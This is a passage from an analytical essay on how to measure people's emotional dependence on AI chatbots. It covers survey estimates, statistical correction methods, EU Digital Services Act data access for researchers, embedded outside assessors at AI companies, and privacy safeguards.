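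| Messages per person in the emotional third, compared with other users | Their share of all messages | Emotional share of their messages |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 20% | 9.5% |
| The same number | 33% | 5.7% |
| Twice as many | 50% | 3.8% |

The difference between a year and a week accounts for only part of the gap between 33 and 0.15 per cent. In the British survey, 8 per cent of adults used AI for support or company every week, still about 50 times OpenAI's figure. The rest of the gap must come from OpenAI's stricter definition, the difference between British adults and ChatGPT users worldwide, and errors in either measurement, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

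Even if the figures are compatible, they could still be wrong. If only a fifth of users sent emotional messages, 9.5 per cent of those users' messages would have to be emotional, which is just as believable.

Even within one study, estimates can vary widely depending on the definition used. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Companionship was the main reason for use for 11.8 per cent, but 51.0 per cent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Of the 237 who donated chats, 92.9 per cent had at least one conversation that a classifier labelled as companionship. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* attributes the 11.8 and 92.9 per cent figures to students, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recruited adult users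 in general.

The highest figure needs some caution. Romantic role-play appeared in 68.0 per cent of the donated sessions, and a user writing a love story may not feel attached to the chatbot. The paper also reports that only 47.8 per cent of people who did not choose companionship as their main use had a companionship conversation. That figure and the highest one could both be right only if at least 86 per cent of donors had chosen companionship, which is very unlikely given that 11.8 per cent of the full sample did.

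### A survey linked to usage records

A more reliable estimate would start with a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. Researchers would give everyone in the sample a dependence questionnaire, with extra questions about decisions and about what AI has replaced. They would also ask permission to link each person's answers to their chat history, browsing or phone records. Data from the people who agree would show how well each type of record predicts measured dependence.

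The OpenAI and MIT study came close to this by linking about 4,000 survey responses to ChatGPT logs, but the respondents were users who chose to answer a pop-up. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before.

Linking sources can show that an obvious proxy is related to well-being in the opposite direction from the one expected. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being, while those who used it for companionship reported lower well-being. An index of total use would have hidden the second group. The study measured well-being at only one point in time, so it can't show what caused the difference, and low well-being is not the same as dependence.

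The linked group has to be large. If 5 per cent of 2,000 people are dependent and 40 per cent of them agree to link their records, researchers will have only 40 dependent people to study. If a trace picks out half of them, the margin of error on that share is about 15 percentage points. Researchers could invite more heavy users and then give each one less weight in the estimate. They could also use questionnaire answers from people who refused to link their records to help correct for donor selection.

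Taking part in a study may change people's behaviour. In the donation study by Cheng and colleagues, some participants resolved to delegate less after they saw charts of their own use. A long-running survey should recruit some new people each time and not show participants their results until they have finished taking part.

### Filling the time between surveys

Between surveys, researchers would have to rely on cheaper traces. Suppose that a linked survey gives these results for 10,000 users, some of whom a classifier has flagged as probably dependent:

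| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 285 | 9,215 | 9,500 |
| Total | 485 | 9,515 | 10,000 |

Estimated dependence is 4.85 per cent. A year later, the classifier flags 800 users instead of 500, but no one has run a new survey. One way to update the estimate is to assume that the rates of dependence are still 40 per cent among flagged users and 3 per cent among the others. This gives 320 + 276 = 596 of 10,000 users, or 6.0 per cent.

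The other way is to assume that the classifier's error rates have stayed the same, so it still flags 41.2 per cent of dependent users and 3.2 per cent of everyone else. Correcting for those errors gives an estimate of 12.7 per cent, more than twice the first.

The first assumption fits when people's behavior changes, such as when more users have the kind of personal chats that sometimes lead to dependence. The second fits when dependence itself rises but dependent users write much as they did before. The flags alone can't show which assumption is right, so researchers need to re-estimate the link at every survey and publish both figures between surveys if they differ this much.

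### Correcting machine labels with a small sample

Researchers may have a small sample with questionnaire answers and a much larger one with only a classifier's labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine them without assuming that the classifier is accurate. For an average, *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, gives a formula that amounts to:

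estimate = average label in the large sample + average of (answer − label) in the small sample

Suppose a classifier labels 9.0 per cent of 100,000 users as dependent. Researchers give the questionnaire to another 1,000 users, chosen at random from the same population. The questionnaire identifies 50 of them (5.0 per cent) as dependent, while the classifier labels 88 (8.8 per cent), including 40 of the 50. The classifier's rate in this sample is 3.8 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 9.0 − 3.8 = 5.2 per cent.

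This correction removes the bias but doesn't make the estimate more precise. The questionnaire alone gives 5.0 per cent, plus or minus 1.4 points, while the combined estimate has a margin of 1.5 points. The classifier wrongly flags 48 of the 1,000 people and misses another 10, and those errors add slightly more noise than the large sample removes.

*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the labels a weight, λ. A weight of 0 ignores the classifier and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In this example, the best weight is about 0.44:

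0.44 × 9.0 + (5.0 − 0.44 × 8.8) ≈ 5.1%

The margin of error falls to 1.1 points, about what 1,500 questionnaires would give without a classifier. Adding the 100,000 machine-labelled users therefore improves precision about as much as 500 extra questionnaires would, and a better classifier would improve it more.

If no suitable classifier exists, researchers may have to train one on the same 1,000 people. Testing it on its own training examples would make it look too accurate. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by training on part of the sample, measuring the errors on the rest, and rotating the parts. They found that this gave more precise results than using one fixed group for training.

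These methods still require the small sample to represent the large one. If attached users refuse to answer the questionnaire, the correction will be wrong however good the classifier is. The methods also assume the questionnaire is accurate, so they can't correct for a scale that misses decision delegation.

### Matching the sample to the population

Poststratification is a form of weighting that uses known population totals. Researchers divide the sample into groups, calculate the rate of dependence in each, and average the rates using each group's known share of the population:

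estimate = sum over groups of (population share × rate in the sample)

Here is an invented example that groups people by how often they use AI:

| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Less frequent users | 50% | 45% | 3% |
| Non-users | 10% | 40% | 0% |

The raw estimate of 7.5 per cent is too high because the sample contains too many daily users. Poststratification, which reweights each group to match its share of the population, reduces the estimate to 0.15 × 15 + 0.45 × 3 = 3.6 per cent.

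No census counts daily users of AI, so the population shares would have to come from a large, high-quality survey and be updated often. If daily users were 20 per cent of the population and less frequent users 40 per cent, the estimate would rise to 4.2 per cent, and researchers still using the old shares would miss the increase. Poststratification also can't correct the bias that arises if dependent daily users are more likely to take part than other daily users.

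Researchers can combine both methods by correcting the machine labels within each group and then weighting each group by its share of the population. This requires enough questionnaire answers in every group, which limits how finely researchers can divide the sample.

### Tests to fix in advance

A tracker that can draw on hundreds of search terms and forum topics will match a few past surveys by chance. Researchers should therefore publish their queries, features, classifier version and method of calculation before they see the results used to test the tracker. They should also build the tracker without some surveys or regions, and test it on those.

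Tests on past data can still include information from the future. Djorno and colleagues warn that common ways of smoothing search data use the whole series, so the smoothed value for March partly depends on April's data. A tracker tested on data smoothed this way will look more accurate than it could have been at the time. Their own method smooths each week using only the data available by then. Choosing search terms can cause the same problem, because a list of popular queries compiled in 2026 contains phrases that nobody would have picked in 2024. The safest test is to publish each new estimate before the matching survey results are known.

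The tracker must then predict each new survey more accurately than carrying the last result forward, a simple baseline that Google Flu Trends failed to beat. For AI dependence, survey noise makes this comparison too easy. Suppose dependence stays at exactly 5 per cent and each survey has 2,000 respondents. Sampling error alone would make the last result miss the next one by about 0.55 percentage points on average. A "tracker" that always gave 5 per cent would miss by only about 0.4 points and would appear more accurate. Researchers should therefore also compare their tracker with the average of all earlier surveys.

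Larger surveys would make the test more informative. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each of two separate surveys. They should also decide in advance how many surveys the test will cover and what would count as failure, so that they can't stop after a year in which the results are favourable by chance.

### What European law offers researchers

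Researchers could do much of this with volunteers, but checking the companies' figures requires access to company data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get data from designated online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit as a very large platform on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Both have until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations.

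The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of data access. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit bodies, can get data that is already publicly accessible on a service. To get non-public data, they must belong to a research institution, pass a vetting process and agree to publish their results free of charge. In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. These include serious harm to mental well-being, so studies of emotional reliance have a plausible legal basis for requesting data.

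The national regulator has 80 working days (about four months) to send the company a request or explain why it can't. The company can propose changes, but it can't refuse on commercial grounds alone. For sensitive data, the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment that the data never leaves. Researchers can also combine the data with other sources, as a linked survey would require. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that the Irish regulator decides on applications for data from services established in Ireland. These probably include ChatGPT, since OpenAI reports under the Act through an Irish company.

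It is unclear whether any of this applies to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation does not cover most conversations. The Act should cover asking ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, but it may not cover discussing whom to vote for.

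Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see more room for access. ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users. But the designation does not appear to separate search from chat, and OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine argue could include the chat function.

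If that argument fails, researchers will have a stronger claim to data on whether ChatGPT replaces web search than to data on emotional reliance. Publicly accessible data won't help much with ChatGPT, because most conversations are private, but access to it could make Reddit posts easier to study. Article 40 doesn't cover companion apps below the threshold at all.

Even with a clear legal right to data, researchers may wait a long time to get it. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) warns of significant legal, technical and organisational barriers. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access even to public data.

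### What outside assessors can see

Some AI companies now voluntarily let outsiders examine their internal work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun getting access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"), reports that six METR researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove certain information, including customer data.

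In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

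None of these announcements includes measuring users' dependence in the assessors' job. But assessors inside a company could check the error rates of the classifiers behind its published figures, which outside researchers can't do. They could also watch the company rerun an old classifier beside a new one.

Readers might still have to take much of the evidence on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. It is less obvious that a classifier's error rate would help them.

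### The privacy objection

Measuring emotional reliance can be intrusive. People may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and labelling someone as attached creates new sensitive information about them. Their chats can also describe partners, children and friends who never agreed to take part. If users learn that researchers are studying such conversations, some may stop confiding in the assistant. They could lose a source of comfort, and measured emotional reliance would fall partly in response to being watched.

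One argument for publishing totals is that it need not expose anyone further, because companies already classify conversations for safety. This is a good argument for auditing existing figures, but a weaker one for creating new labels or linking chats to named survey respondents. Those steps need explicit consent, even though the people with the most intimate conversations may be the most likely to refuse.

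Researchers can also limit what they receive. Cheng and colleagues received only labels and dates, and they have made their donation tool and code public. But the tool still sent participants' text to another company's language model. Running a model on the participant's own device would avoid that, although a model small enough to run there might make more mistakes. Secure environments protect text from leaks, but the researchers inside may still read it.

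A technique called randomised response can hide each person's answer to a questionnaire. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers honestly if it lands heads and says "yes" if it lands tails. If 5 per cent are dependent, about 52.5 per cent will say "yes", and researchers can recover the true share by doubling that figure and subtracting 100.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error grows from about 1 percentage point to 4.4, and matching the original precision would take about 21 times as many respondents. The answers would also be little use in a linked survey, because about 95 per cent of the people who said "yes" would have done so only because their coin landed tails.
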